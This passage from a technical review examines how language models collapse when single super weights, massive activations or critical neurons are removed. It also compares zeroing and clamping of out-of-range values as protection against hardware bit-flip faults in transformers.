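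Removing one weight is normally harmless, but a super weight is multiplied by a very large input, and the product makes up most of the neuron's value. That value is a massive activation. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al.) describes these rare, huge values as indispensable bias terms. Removing the super weight shrank the value by 75 percent.

The damaged model favours common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the healthy model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4 percent. Without the super weight, its top prediction is "the", at 9.0 percent. The damaged model still scored 39.6 percent on the easier half of a science test with mostly four options per question, where guessing would score about 25 percent. Yu and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the loss of accuracy when they describe it as a fall to guessing. When the model had to produce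 the last word of a passage itself, its score fell from 73.5 to 0.5 percent.

Yu and colleagues then removed the super weight but restored the massive activation by hand. Average accuracy rose to 50.1 percent, recovering about 42 percent of what was lost. This partial recovery suggests that the weight also matters through its smaller effects on other tokens. The true recovery may be lower, because two of the seven restored scores match the healthy model's to the second decimal place, which looks like a copying error. Without those two tests, recovery is about 31 percent.

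Most of the models examined have between one and three super weights, and none has more than six. All the super weights are in down projections, and several often feed the same neuron position. In OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, four super weights in four different blocks write to channel 269. If these weights are redundant, removing only some of them may do less damage than removing all four.

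### Large weights that a model can do without

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment on ten models. They took the super weight positions for five of the models from the earlier work, and all five collapsed. Perplexity rose from 13.1 to 47,951 in OLMo-1B after they zeroed two weights, and became infinite in Mistral-7B after they zeroed one.

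For the other five models, Subramanian and colleagues had no published positions, so they zeroed the two largest weights in the down projections. This had almost no effect on perplexity, which stayed at 8.92 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 9.51 in Llama-3.2-3B, 11.96 in Llama-3.2-1B and 12.21 in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and moved from 24.08 to 24.04 in Gemma-2-9B. The largest weights in the Qwen model have a magnitude of 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, so a weight's size alone is a poor guide to whether zeroing it will harm the model.

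Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the collapse doesn't occur in all language models, but their experiment can't establish this because they changed both the models and the selection method. Yu and colleagues found super weights by looking for large values entering and leaving a down projection, and a weight can produce such values without being among the largest. Qin and colleagues made Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B collapse by masking four to eleven neurons. At least these three models therefore probably have critical units, but not where the largest weights are.

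OLMo-7B was a partial exception among the models that collapsed. Its perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but its accuracy on the science test fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent. Subramanian and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in accuracy to the model's larger capacity. They also zeroed only two of its four known super weights, which may have contributed.

### Collapse without a large rise in perplexity

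In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that are strongly active whatever the task. They gave each model four prompts, on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a multilingual task, and kept the neurons that ranked among the most active in their layer for all four. Zeroing these "keystone neurons" reduced scores on four tests to zero in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, including mixture-of-experts models.

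The sets are larger than those of Qin and colleagues. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct needed 90 masked neurons and Qwen3-8B needed 126, which is still only about 0.01 percent of either model. Masking the same number of random neurons usually did little, but it cut Qwen3-8B's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 94.2 to 63.8 percent.

A model can collapse without a large rise in perplexity. With its keystone neurons turned off, Qwen3-8B scored zero on every test, yet its perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5. A likely reason is that a perplexity test supplies the correct preceding words at every step. When the model writes an answer, it has to continue from its own words, so small errors can build up.

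This may explain why Qin and colleagues saw no collapse when they chose neurons by activation size. They measured only perplexity in that comparison, and a rise like Qwen3-8B's would have looked modest even if the model could no longer answer a question. The difference may also have other causes, since the studies used different models and Ji and colleagues ranked neurons within each layer.

Holding critical neurons at other fixed values can also make the model fail. Ji and colleagues fixed the keystone neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at their average values over a response, and separately at their values for the first generated token. Both brought all four test scores to zero. At least for this set of 90 neurons, the model depends on values that vary from token to token.

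### One channel in two similar models

LLaDA-8B and Llama-3.1-8B have nearly the same architecture but were trained differently. Llama learned to predict the next token. LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which starts from a sequence of masked tokens and fills them in over many steps. In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) removed each model's channel with the largest values and tested both models on a small set of school mathematics problems.

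Both models initially scored 83 percent. Setting channel 291 to zero lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score to 79 percent, while setting channel 3848 to zero lowered LLaDA-8B's to 0 percent. When asked for the total price of 16 glasses, the damaged LLaDA-8B wrote "buy" over and over.

In LLaDA-8B, one channel's values are up to five times as large as those of the next largest channel, and they stay large for every token through the first half of the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the largest channels are similar in size, and a different one is largest in almost every layer. Removing the largest channel therefore takes away much more from LLaDA-8B.

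Conzelmann and colleagues say that this fragility has no parallel in next-token models of similar size. That claim is hard to reconcile with Mistral-7B, a next-token model that collapsed when Subramanian and colleagues zeroed one weight. Ji and colleagues also made the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B collapse by disabling 90 neurons. Conzelmann and colleagues' comparison does show that removing the channel with the largest values can make one model collapse and barely harm another.

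It's less clear that diffusion training causes the difference. Conzelmann and colleagues trained two 160-million-parameter models under identical conditions, one for diffusion and one for next-token prediction. Neither developed a dominant channel, which they expected at such a small scale. DREAM-7B, a diffusion model that started from the weights of a Qwen model, behaves much like the original Qwen. So the evidence for a single fatal channel in diffusion models comes only from LLaDA-8B.

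### Every token or a single value

Most hardware faults change far fewer values than these experiments do. Masking applies to every token, so removing Gemma-7B's three critical neurons over a 1,000-token text replaces 3,000 values, while dropping one flagged value after a transient fault replaces one. In the two Llama models with full combination tests, zeroing a single critical neuron for every token was nearly harmless, so dropping one of its values for one token should be even safer.

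This reassurance doesn't apply to every model. Massive activations often occur at a single token position, so setting one value there to zero could remove most of a signal that the model needs throughout the text.

Persistent faults in stored weights are closer to the ablation experiments. If a memory check found an uncorrectable error in Llama-7B's super weight and set the weight to zero, the model would be useless until the system reloaded the weight. A random weight fault has only about a one in seven billion chance of hitting this weight, but Yu and colleagues published its position, so an attacker who can choose which bits to flip could target it.

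## Why one missing value can do so much damage

When Llama-2-7B processes a short sentence, the residual path holds about 40,000 values after each block. Sun et al. found that at most four of them are massive activations, which they define as values above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. The largest is about 2,600, while the median magnitude is 0.2. Massive activations appear only in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In Llama-2-13B they appear only at the first token, so there are just two, however long the text is.

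### A constant stored in a token

These values hardly depend on the text. Across 100 texts, the largest one in Llama-2-13B averaged −1,277.5, with a standard deviation of 14.6, about 1 percent of the mean's size. For a value of median size in the same model, the standard deviation was twice the mean. The weights behind such values are just as consistent. When Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 text samples through OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest spikes every time.

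To test whether the models need these values, Sun et al. then set the massive activations to zero in the block where they first appear and let the rest of the computation run normally. In a second version, they replaced each value with its average over 100 texts. Accuracy in the table is the mean over five tests.

| Massive activations | Llama-2-7B, perplexity | Llama-2-7B, accuracy | Llama-2-13B, perplexity | Llama-2-13B, accuracy |
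|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did no harm. The models evidently need the massive activations to be present, but a stored average works as well as the computed value. Sun et al. conclude that these activations act as biases, and found the same pattern in the image model CLIP.

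Llama-2-13B collapsed when Sun et al. set just two values per text to zero. They zeroed both together, so their test doesn't show whether losing one would be enough. The super weight experiment in Llama-7B suggests that it sometimes is, since removing that weight shrank a single massive activation and ruined the model.

### How the value gets there

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations to one or two feed-forward layers near the start of the model. In Llama models, the feed-forward half of a block widens the vector twice, with two different matrices, and multiplies the results entry by entry. This makes the output roughly quadratic in the input. For the massive channels, a single direction dominates:

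value ≈ λ (s · h)²

Here h is the token's normalized vector, s is a fixed direction of length 1, and λ is a large constant. A normalized vector with d entries has length √d, so the value equals λ d cos²θ, where θ is the angle between h and s. (The paper's last step has √d cos θ, which doesn't match the squared expression before it.) For a vector in a random direction, cos²θ averages 1/d, so the value is about λ. A vector that points along s gives λd, which in Llama-2-7B is 4,096 times as large. One layer can therefore produce a very large value for one token and ordinary values for the rest.

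The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear transformation to it in every text. Training has shaped that transformation so that the result lines up with s. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each vocabulary entry in first position in seven models, and more than 98 percent of the entries developed massive activations in each model. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early blocks, which has a similar effect.

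Once the value is on the residual path, it stays there because what later blocks add is typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end of the model, one or a few blocks cancel it by adding roughly the same value with the opposite sign. In Llama-2-7B, the value appears in the second of 32 blocks and disappears in the 31st. If a protection mechanism zeroes it in the second block, it is missing from nearly all the other blocks.

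### What normalization does with a large value

Take a token vector with 4,096 entries, one of them 1,000 and the rest of size 1. Its root mean square is

√((1,000² + 4,095 × 1²) / 4,096) ≈ 15.7

Dividing by this number gives about 0.064 for the ordinary entries and 63.9 for the large one, just under the maximum possible value of √4,096 = 64. Setting the large entry to zero lowers the root mean square to about 1.0, so the ordinary entries become about 1.0 after division. Changing one value has made the entries in every other channel nearly 16 times larger. The next layer was trained on vectors in which these entries were close to zero at this token.

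By the same arithmetic, zeroing can also repair a vector. If a fault turns one of 4,096 entries of size 1 into 1,000, normalization reduces the others to 0.064 instead of leaving them at 1.0. Setting the faulty entry to zero brings the others back to 1.0 and leaves only one wrong entry. But when a check finds the value of 1,000, this vector looks identical to the previous one, where setting that value to zero ruins the vector.

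The large value may matter mainly for its effect on the other entries. After normalization, models multiply each channel by a learned factor. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that this factor is far below average for outlier channels, for example 0.006 compared with 1. That factor would shrink the 63.9 in the example to 0.38. The outlier would then contribute little to the next layer directly, but it would still make the other entries smaller. Qiu and colleagues call this outlier-driven rescaling.

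They also describe channels that are large for nearly every token, such as channel 1423 of Qwen3-235B-A22B, and call them residual sinks. Zeroing a residual sink changes the normalization of almost every token, whereas zeroing a massive activation changes it for only one or a few. This probably helps explain why LLaDA-8B collapses when channel 3848 is removed. That channel is large at every position, and Conzelmann and colleagues compare it to a learned constant bias.

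### Attention sinks

If the missing value belongs to a single token, the damage can reach other tokens only through attention. A head (one of several attention computations that run in parallel in a block) must assign attention shares that add up to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. In that case, the shares go largely to the first token in most language models, whatever that token is. A token that attracts attention in this way is called an attention sink. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) summarizes one interpretation, in which the sink acts as a bias that absorbs surplus attention without contributing to the values.

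Massive activations make this possible because normalization leaves the token with little besides its massive channels, which keep almost the same proportions in every text. The key matrix therefore turns the token into nearly the same key every time. In many heads, the queries of other tokens match this key better than any other key. Sun et al. found that in Llama-2-7B, most attention went to the two tokens with massive activations from the third block onwards. Before softmax, the attention scores of these two tokens were slightly positive, while many of the other scores were negative.

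To see what the sink adds, Sun et al. split the output of attention for token k into two parts:

zₖ = Σ(i in C) aₖᵢ vᵢ + Σ(i not in C) aₖᵢ vᵢ

C is the set of sink tokens, aₖᵢ are the attention shares, and vᵢ are the value vectors. The first sum was nearly identical for every token k, so it acts as a constant. It is also small because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, sink tokens have unusually short value vectors.

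An example with made-up scores shows what happens when the sink disappears. Suppose a token attends to 100 tokens, and the sink scores 2 while the other 99 score −4 each. After softmax, the sink receives 80 percent of the attention and the other 99 tokens share 20 percent. Zeroing the massive activation lowers the sink's score to −4, like the rest. Every token then receives 1 percent, so the share going to the 99 ordinary tokens rises from 20 to 99 percent. A head that was adding very little now adds a blend of 99 irrelevant tokens. The same happens in every head that relied on the sink, and each block passes its distorted output to the next.

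Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, tested this chain in Llama-3-8B. Suppressing the massive activations in three channels deleted the attention sink. Li also measured how much repeated rounds of attention can temporarily amplify differences between tokens, where 1 means no amplification. The score rose from 1.4 to 7.4, so the sink seems to keep the mixing of tokens stable as well as absorbing attention. The causal evidence comes only from Llama-3-8B, because other parts of the model do the same job in GPT-2 and Pythia-410m, which use a different kind of normalization.

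The damage can also persist, because the model reuses the stored keys and values of earlier tokens. If a protection mechanism zeroes the first token's massive activation while the model processes the prompt, the resulting incorrect keys stay in memory until the answer is complete.

### Models that survive the loss

In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison of zero and mean on a much wider range of models. They began each text with the special start-of-text token, which Sun et al. had left out by default. The table shows some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text.

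| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 2.62 × 10⁷ | 4.99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Setting the values to their mean worked in all of these models, including those that collapsed when the values were set to zero. But zeroing did little harm in several of the models, and OLMo-2-7B had no massive activations. The original claim that massive activations are indispensable is therefore too broad.

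Llama-3.2-3B collapsed here, but it was one of the models that were unharmed when Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest down-projection weights. It evidently depends on a few huge values but not on its largest weights.

Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would collapse. The damage tended only weakly to be worse in models where the values rise sharply in the first few blocks, stay constant and fall sharply at the end, and Gemma-7B collapses without following this pattern. The tendency may partly reflect the test itself, which zeroes the values only where they first appear. In Falcon-2-11B, which did not collapse, the massive activations grow in several steps, so later blocks may rebuild what the test removed. A protection mechanism that zeroed large values after every block would remove the rebuilt values too, so the harmless results in the table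 are limited evidence that such a mechanism would be safe.

Researchers also disagree about whether models need massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different kinds of normalization. Adding a normalization step at the end of each block cut the largest value from 3,818 to 520. Perplexity was 9.8, versus 10.1 for the standard design, and attention sinks remained about as common. Replacing normalization with a function that treats each entry separately cut the largest value to 153. Perplexity was 10.0 and sinks were even more common, so massive activations are only one way to create them.

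Qiu and colleagues got a much worse result with a similar replacement in a 2-billion-parameter model. Training diverged at the usual learning rate. At the only rate that worked, the final loss was 0.259 higher, which means about 30 percent higher perplexity. The learning rate may explain some of the disagreement, because Sun, Canziani and colleagues used a lower standard rate than any that Qiu and colleagues tried.

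In a second experiment, Qiu and colleagues kept normalization but capped the values on the residual path during training. With a cap of 100, training diverged. They then added a gate that lets attention scale down its own output, so the model no longer needed a sink to do this. With the gate, training succeeded even with a cap of 10, and the loss rose by only 0.003. Most of the harm from removing large values therefore seems to come through attention, at least during training.

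Some recent models have such alternatives built in, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which uses learned sinks and has no massive activations. A model trained to use massive activations can't switch to another method when a protection mechanism removes them.

### Are critical neurons just outliers?

Qin and colleagues say they ruled out the possibility that their critical neurons are merely outliers of scale. If they are right, the mechanism above doesn't fully explain the collapse they observed. They offer two tests of normalization, in addition to precision tests that exclude only rounding errors.

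In the first test, they compared normalization values before and after masking in three small models and reported an average change of exactly zero at every precision. That is hard to believe if the values were the root mean square of the vectors entering normalization, because masking raised perplexity by a factor of at least 28,000, so those vectors must have changed. Exactly zero would make sense if they measured something masking can't affect, such as the learned scale factors or the root mean square after normalization, which is always 1. In either case, the test provides little evidence about outliers.

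In the second test, they removed normalization from one layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at a time. Perplexity with the critical neurons masked stayed between about 67,000 and 3.8 million, so no single normalization step is responsible. The steps could still cause the damage together, because a massive activation passes through normalization in nearly every block, and removing one step leaves the others in place.

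The better evidence that size doesn't make neurons critical is that masking the neurons with the largest activations has only a modest effect. If size made neurons critical, a list of the largest should include the critical ones. But a ranking by average size could still miss them. If a neuron reaches 1,000 at the first token of a 1,000-token text, that value adds only 1 to its average.

Several of Qin and colleagues' results fit the outlier account quite well. They found the critical neurons mostly in down projections near the start and end of the model, where feed-forward layers also create and cancel massive activations. The account also fits the sudden collapse. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries, four of size 1,000 and the rest of size 1. Normalization shrinks the ordinary entries to 0.032. If any three of the large entries are removed, the ordinary entries come out at 0.064, and removing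 the fourth raises them to 1.0. This resembles the Llama models that kept working until all four critical neurons were gone.

Reversing the sign of the critical neurons did far less harm than zeroing them. This makes sense if size is what matters, because the root mean square depends only on squares, so the other entries are just as small after normalization. Halving the values also did little harm, which makes sense because an entry of 500 in the single-outlier example would still come out of normalization at 63.5.

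However, normalization of a constant outlier can't fully explain the damage to the two large models in that experiment. Cutting the entry to 300 would still give 62.6, yet the same reduction in the critical neurons ruined both models. Normalization can't explain the keystone neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct either, since that model also failed with those neurons fixed at their averages.

Most of Qin and colleagues' critical neurons are probably involved in producing or cancelling massive activations, but nobody has shown this directly. Qin and colleagues leave the connection with attention sinks to future work. A direct test would record the critical neurons' normal values at each token, then replace them with their means, using separate means for the first token and the rest, as Owen and colleagues did. If the model kept working, the neurons would be supplying constants, which an engineer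 could store in advance. If it collapsed, the neurons would be carrying information about the text, and no fixed replacement would be enough.

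## Zeroing only the values that are out of range

Zero is a good replacement when a value is wrong and its neuron normally holds a small value. Most of the faults that ruin an output meet both conditions, because most neurons hold small values and the most harmful bit flips make them enormous. Zeroing only the values outside a layer's normal range therefore leaves nearly all healthy values unchanged. In tests on small transformers, this restored most of the lost performance at fault rates that otherwise made the models useless.

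### Clipped activations in image networks

Engineers first used this idea in image networks. In *FT-ClipAct*, Hoang, Hanif and Shafique (2019) flipped bits in the stored weights of two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-16. The original weights were close to zero, so flipping a high bit from 0 to 1 made a weight much larger, and the layers then produced values well above any seen without flipped bits.

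Their remedy changes the activation function. Both networks use ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. The clipped version also zeroes everything above a threshold T:

f(x) = x if 0 ≤ x ≤ T, and 0 otherwise

Despite the name, a value above T becomes zero rather than T. The idea came partly from dropout, a training method that sets random neurons to zero. Zero is also safe because healthy ReLU neurons often output it, so the later layers are already trained to handle it.

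To choose the threshold T, Hoang and colleagues record the largest healthy value in each layer, then search between zero and that maximum. They inject faults at several rates and score each threshold by the area under the curve of accuracy against fault rate. The search divides the interval into three equal parts, scores the four boundaries, keeps the part or parts next to the best-scoring boundary, and repeats. The best threshold was always below the healthy maximum, so the tuned network may zero a few healthy values, but it also zeroes more faulty values.

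AlexNet normally classifies 72.8 percent of a set of small photographs correctly. At a fault rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the unprotected network averaged 51.16 percent and the protected one 69.36 percent. The worst runs differed more, even at a tenth of that rate, where the unprotected network scored 13.66 percent and the protected one stayed close to normal.

Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, presented Ranger, a method that lowers an out-of-range value to the bound instead of setting it to zero. This is now usually called clamping. They reasoned that a network tolerates moderate errors, so it's enough to make a huge error moderate. With one flipped bit per run, Ranger cut the share of wrong outputs from 14.92 to 0.44 percent across six image classifiers.

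Clamping also rarely changes healthy values. In VGG16, healthy values exceeded the bounds in 5 of 50,000 cases, and accuracy without faults stayed at 64.72 percent. The results don't show whether zeroing or clamping is better, because Hoang and colleagues damaged weights while Chen and colleagues damaged computed values.

### Range-guided drop in transformers

Ma and colleagues compared the two replacements in transformers. They run the model without faults and record a lower and an upper bound, y_min and y_max, for the output of each layer. Range-guided drop and clamping then use the same bounds:

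drop(y) = y if y_min ≤ y ≤ y_max, and 0 otherwise

clamp(y) = y_min if y < y_min, y_max if y > y_max, and y otherwise

In a layer with bounds of −20 and 20, dropping and clamping both leave a fault-free value of 0.5 unchanged. If a fault changes that value to 32,768, dropping sets it to 0 and clamping sets it to 20.

The image-network methods always check the range of every value. For the matrix products in a transformer, Ma and colleagues first use a checksum, which computes the sum of a layer's outputs in two ways. If the two sums differ by more than a threshold τ, which allows for rounding, the method applies the range check to the layer's whole output. Otherwise the output passes through unchanged, so a healthy value outside the bounds survives as long as its layer computes correctly. Activation functions have no checksum, so the range check there is always on.

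Each module takes some time to run, so Ma and colleagues add them to one type of layer at a time. They inject faults into the whole model, try a module in each type of layer, and keep the one that raises accuracy most. They repeat this with the remaining types until accuracy is back to normal. The steps for DistilBERT at an error rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵ were as follows.

| Layer type added | Accuracy |
|---|---|
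| None | 53.1% |
| Value | 58.2% |
| Key | 77.3% |
| Down projection | 85.3% |
| Attention output projection | 91.5% |
| Widening | 93.4% |

DistilBERT scores 92.9 percent without faults, so the last figure is slightly too good and probably reflects chance.

For six layer types, this greedy search needs at most 21 tests, compared with 64 for trying every combination. The saving grows quickly with the number of places. Marian, a translation model, has 19 places and needs at most 190 tests instead of 524,288. With faults, adding twelve modules raised Marian's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 4.8 to 48.2. Its score without faults was 49.0.

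The search can underestimate how much protecting a module helps, because it tests each module while other layers are still faulty. Protecting DistilBERT's value layers gained only 5 points, but also protecting the key layers gained another 19. In Marian, Ma and colleagues had to add two modules at once because each contributed so little.

### Results against clamping

The table shows each method's recovery. The first two rows come from the 2023 study and the rest from 2026.

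| Model | Faults | Error rate | Dropping | Clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | Outputs, one bit each | 10⁻³ | 99% | 99% |
| Vision Transformer | Outputs, eight bits each | 10⁻³ | 99.9% | 7% |
| DistilBERT and Vision Transformer | Outputs | 10⁻³ | 94.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-2 | Weights | 10⁻⁷ | 64% | 13% |
| Marian | Weights | up to 10⁻⁷ | about 99% | about 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Outputs | up to 10⁻⁶, average | 75.9% | 23.6% |

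The second row shows the largest difference. The Vision Transformer normally scores 98.94 percent on a test with ten classes. With eight bits flipped in one of every thousand outputs, it scored 10 percent, no better than guessing. Clamping raised the score to 16.19 percent, and dropping raised it to 98.88 percent. But when Ma and colleagues flipped only one bit per faulty output, the two methods tied.

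The number of enormous values can explain both results. These are 32-bit numbers, so a single random flip hits the top exponent bit one time in 32, while eight flips hit it one time in four. In the eight-bit test, clamping began to fail at an error rate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, when about 8 in 100,000 outputs had a flipped top exponent bit. In the single-bit test, only about 3 in 100,000 did, even at the highest error rate. A model can apparently tolerate some values clamped to a bound, but not several times as many. Chen and colleagues assumed at most one fault per run because soft errors are rare. Under that assumption, the choice between the methods may hardly matter for output errors.

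Clamping works less well than dropping against weight errors. A damaged weight can push its neuron out of range for nearly every token, so clamping keeps the neuron at one bound or the other. Dropping keeps it at zero, in effect ablating it, and a model can usually do without an ordinary neuron. GPT-2 normally predicts the last word of a passage correctly 62.4 percent of the time, and the weight errors in the table reduced this to almost zero. The recovery figures correspond to an accuracy of about 40 percent with dropping and 8 percent with clamping.

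In GPT-2's result, the fault rate of 10⁻⁷ probably applies to each bit. GPT-2's blocks hold about 85 million weights, so this rate gives about 270 flips per run, eight or nine of them in the top exponent bit. If the rate meant one random flip per ten million weights, only about a quarter of the runs would include a flipped top exponent bit, and average accuracy could not have fallen to nearly zero. At the per-bit rate, dropping would have disabled eight or nine neurons in a typical run. Removing that many random neurons is usually harmless, so the 36 percent shortfall in recovery suggests that some of these neurons mattered or that some errors stayed within the bounds.

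The 2023 results for weight errors in Marian look even better but are less reliable. Ma and colleagues reported a BLEU score of 52.42 with dropping at a rate of 10⁻⁴, compared with 52.71 without faults. In the 2026 study, the score with dropping was only a little above 35 at 10⁻⁶. The later study seems to count rates differently, since its unprotected model collapsed at a rate about 32 times lower, but even after correcting for this, the earlier score is higher at a higher fault rate. In their abstract, Ma and colleagues also attribute a score of 50.77 at 10⁻³ to activation errors, but in the results section they attribute it to weight errors.

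Llama-3.1-8B is the only large language model in either study. It normally answers 75.5 percent of a set of yes-or-no reading questions correctly. Dropping recovered much less of its lost accuracy than in the smaller models, although the error rates were lower. Size may be part of the reason, because it computes about 33 times as many layer outputs per token as DistilBERT, so the same error rate produces many more faults.

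### The cost of a replacement

A short calculation shows why zero is usually the better choice. Suppose a neuron's correct value x varies from token to token with mean μ and variance σ², and a fault makes it unreadable. If a protection mechanism puts a fixed number r in its place, the average squared error is

E[(x − r)²] = σ² + (μ − r)²

The first term is the natural variation of the neuron, which no fixed replacement can remove. The second depends on how far the replacement is from the mean. Here are two made-up neurons:

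| | Ordinary neuron | Neuron with a massive activation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean μ | 0 | 1,000 |
| Standard deviation σ | 1 | 10 |
| Upper bound | 20 | 1,050 |
| Cost of zero | 1 | 1,000,100 |
| Cost of the bound | 401 | 2,600 |
| Cost of the mean | 1 | 100 |

For the ordinary neuron, clamping gives 401 times the mean squared error of dropping, because the bound is the most extreme value the layer produces in healthy runs and the correct value is almost never near it. For the other neuron, dropping gives nearly 400 times the error of clamping. In general, dropping gives a lower error than clamping to an upper bound B when the neuron's mean is below B/2, regardless of its variance. Most neurons in a layer meet this condition easily, since a few outliers usually set the layer's bounds.

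This is only an illustration, because squared error is not the same as task loss. The effect of an error depends on how much later layers use the neuron, so a modest error in one neuron can make the model fail while a large error in another has little effect. The formula also treats each value separately, but normalization makes every entry of a vector depend on the others.

Ma and colleagues give a different explanation. They argue that clamping disturbs the order of the attention scores, so tokens attend to the wrong places, while dropping preserves the scores' relative distribution. But either method can disturb the order. Suppose three tokens have scores of 5, 3 and 1, a fault makes one score enormous, and the upper bound is 20. If the fault hits the 1, clamping moves that token from last place to first, while dropping leaves it last. If it hits the 5, clamping keeps that token first,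 while dropping moves it to last. The better method depends on whether the correct score was closer to zero or to the bound, as in the cost formula.

The order of the scores also can't explain why protecting the value layers helped most, because attention never ranks those layers' outputs. In the Vision Transformer, at an error rate of 10⁻⁵, dropping out-of-range values in the value layers alone raised accuracy from 28.1 to 70.8 percent.

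The difference could also come simply from how the two methods handle invalid values. Some bit flips produce an invalid value, which is neither above nor below any bound. The formula for dropping turns it into zero, while the formula for clamping, taken literally, lets it through. Ma and colleagues don't describe how their code handles such values. This difference in handling probably isn't the main cause, since the single-bit test must also have produced some invalid values and clamping did well there.

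### Tests that may favour dropping

In the Llama-3.1-8B experiment, Ma and colleagues also tried recomputing a result whenever the checksum showed an error. This recovered 54.8 percent of the loss on average, compared with 75.9 percent for dropping. A fresh computation can do worse than a zero because, in this test, it suffers faults at the same rate as the first. A layer with 4,096 outputs per token computes about 410,000 values for a 100-token prompt, so at an error rate of 10⁻⁶, a second run would contain a new fault about one time in three.

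On ordinary hardware, recomputing would almost always restore the exact value. The result therefore supports dropping only on hardware that fails very often. However, dropping has a clear advantage when the fault is in a stored weight, because recomputing with the damaged weight gives the same wrong answer.

The calibration data matters too. In 2023, Ma and colleagues took the bounds from part of the training data. The 2026 paper mentions the evaluation data in one place and the training data in another. If the bounds came from the test inputs, no healthy value in the fault-free test can fall outside them, so the experiment can't show how often the method would zero healthy values in practice.

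The 2026 paper also gives a formula for choosing the bounds. It minimizes the total change that suppression makes to fault-free outputs:

J = Σₙ ‖Yₙ − Sup(Yₙ)‖

Here Yₙ is the output of layer n, and Sup is either dropping or clamping. J is zero for any bounds that include every healthy value, even infinitely wide ones, so it penalizes bounds that are too narrow but not bounds that are too wide. Hoang and colleagues avoided this problem by injecting faults while they tuned the threshold.

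Dropping added 4.63 percent to GPT-2's runtime, and clamping added 0.37 percent. Marian took 42.4 percent less time with dropping than it did unprotected under the same faults, which Ma and colleagues attribute to more stable translations. An unprotected Marian without faults would presumably be at least as fast as the protected one.

### Healthy values outside the bounds

Dropping becomes worse than clamping when a healthy value is flagged by mistake. Suppose the upper bound is 1,050 and a healthy massive activation reaches 1,060 on some unusual text. Clamping lowers it by only 10, which would hardly affect the model's output, while dropping lowers it by the full 1,060 and may remove a value that the model needs throughout the text.

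Bounds that exclude rare values would make this happen constantly. If an engineer set the bounds to include 99.99 percent of a layer's values, they could exclude all the massive activations, since Llama-2-7B has at most four among about 40,000 values. The tuning method of Hoang and colleagues should rule out such bounds, because it measures accuracy, which would drop sharply when the model collapsed.

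The checksum prevents most false alarms in the matrix products, because the module checks the range only when the checksum detects an error in the layer. But the module then checks every token in the layer's output, including tokens the error didn't affect. At the high error rates in these experiments, nearly every layer contains an error, so the checksum prevents few false alarms.

It also helps that the modules check what each layer adds to the residual path, not the running sum. Only a few layers write a massive activation or cancel it later, so a false alarm could do this kind of damage only in those layers. Zeroing the value that cancels the activation would instead do harm by leaving the massive activation in the vector until the end of the model.

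*Global Clipper*, by Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues, tested both replacements without a checksum in transformers that find objects in pictures, with one flipped bit per run. In DINO-DETR, the two methods did about equally well. Without either, computation faults led to wrong detections in 6.0 percent of runs on a set of driving images. Restricting only the activation functions left this rate between 5.7 and 6.3 percent, but also restricting the linear layers in the attention blocks reduced it to zero with either method.

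The results for a related model, Lite-DETR, were very different. Its average precision on a set of everyday photographs was 75.5 percent without faults and 73.0 percent with computation faults. Clamping after the activation functions raised the score with faults to 75.0 percent, but zeroing there lowered it to 55.5 percent. The faults alone had lowered the score by only 2.5 points, so zeroing must have caused most of the drop, probably because it set healthy values to zero. Clamping would do little harm to the same values if they were only slightly out of range.

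Syed and colleagues don't establish the cause. They recommend a hybrid that zeroes values after the activation functions and clamps them in the linear layers. The hybrid scored 75.0 percent, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that zeroing after the activation functions reduced the score to 55.5 percent. The hybrid may have worked differently from its description.

### Faults inside the bounds

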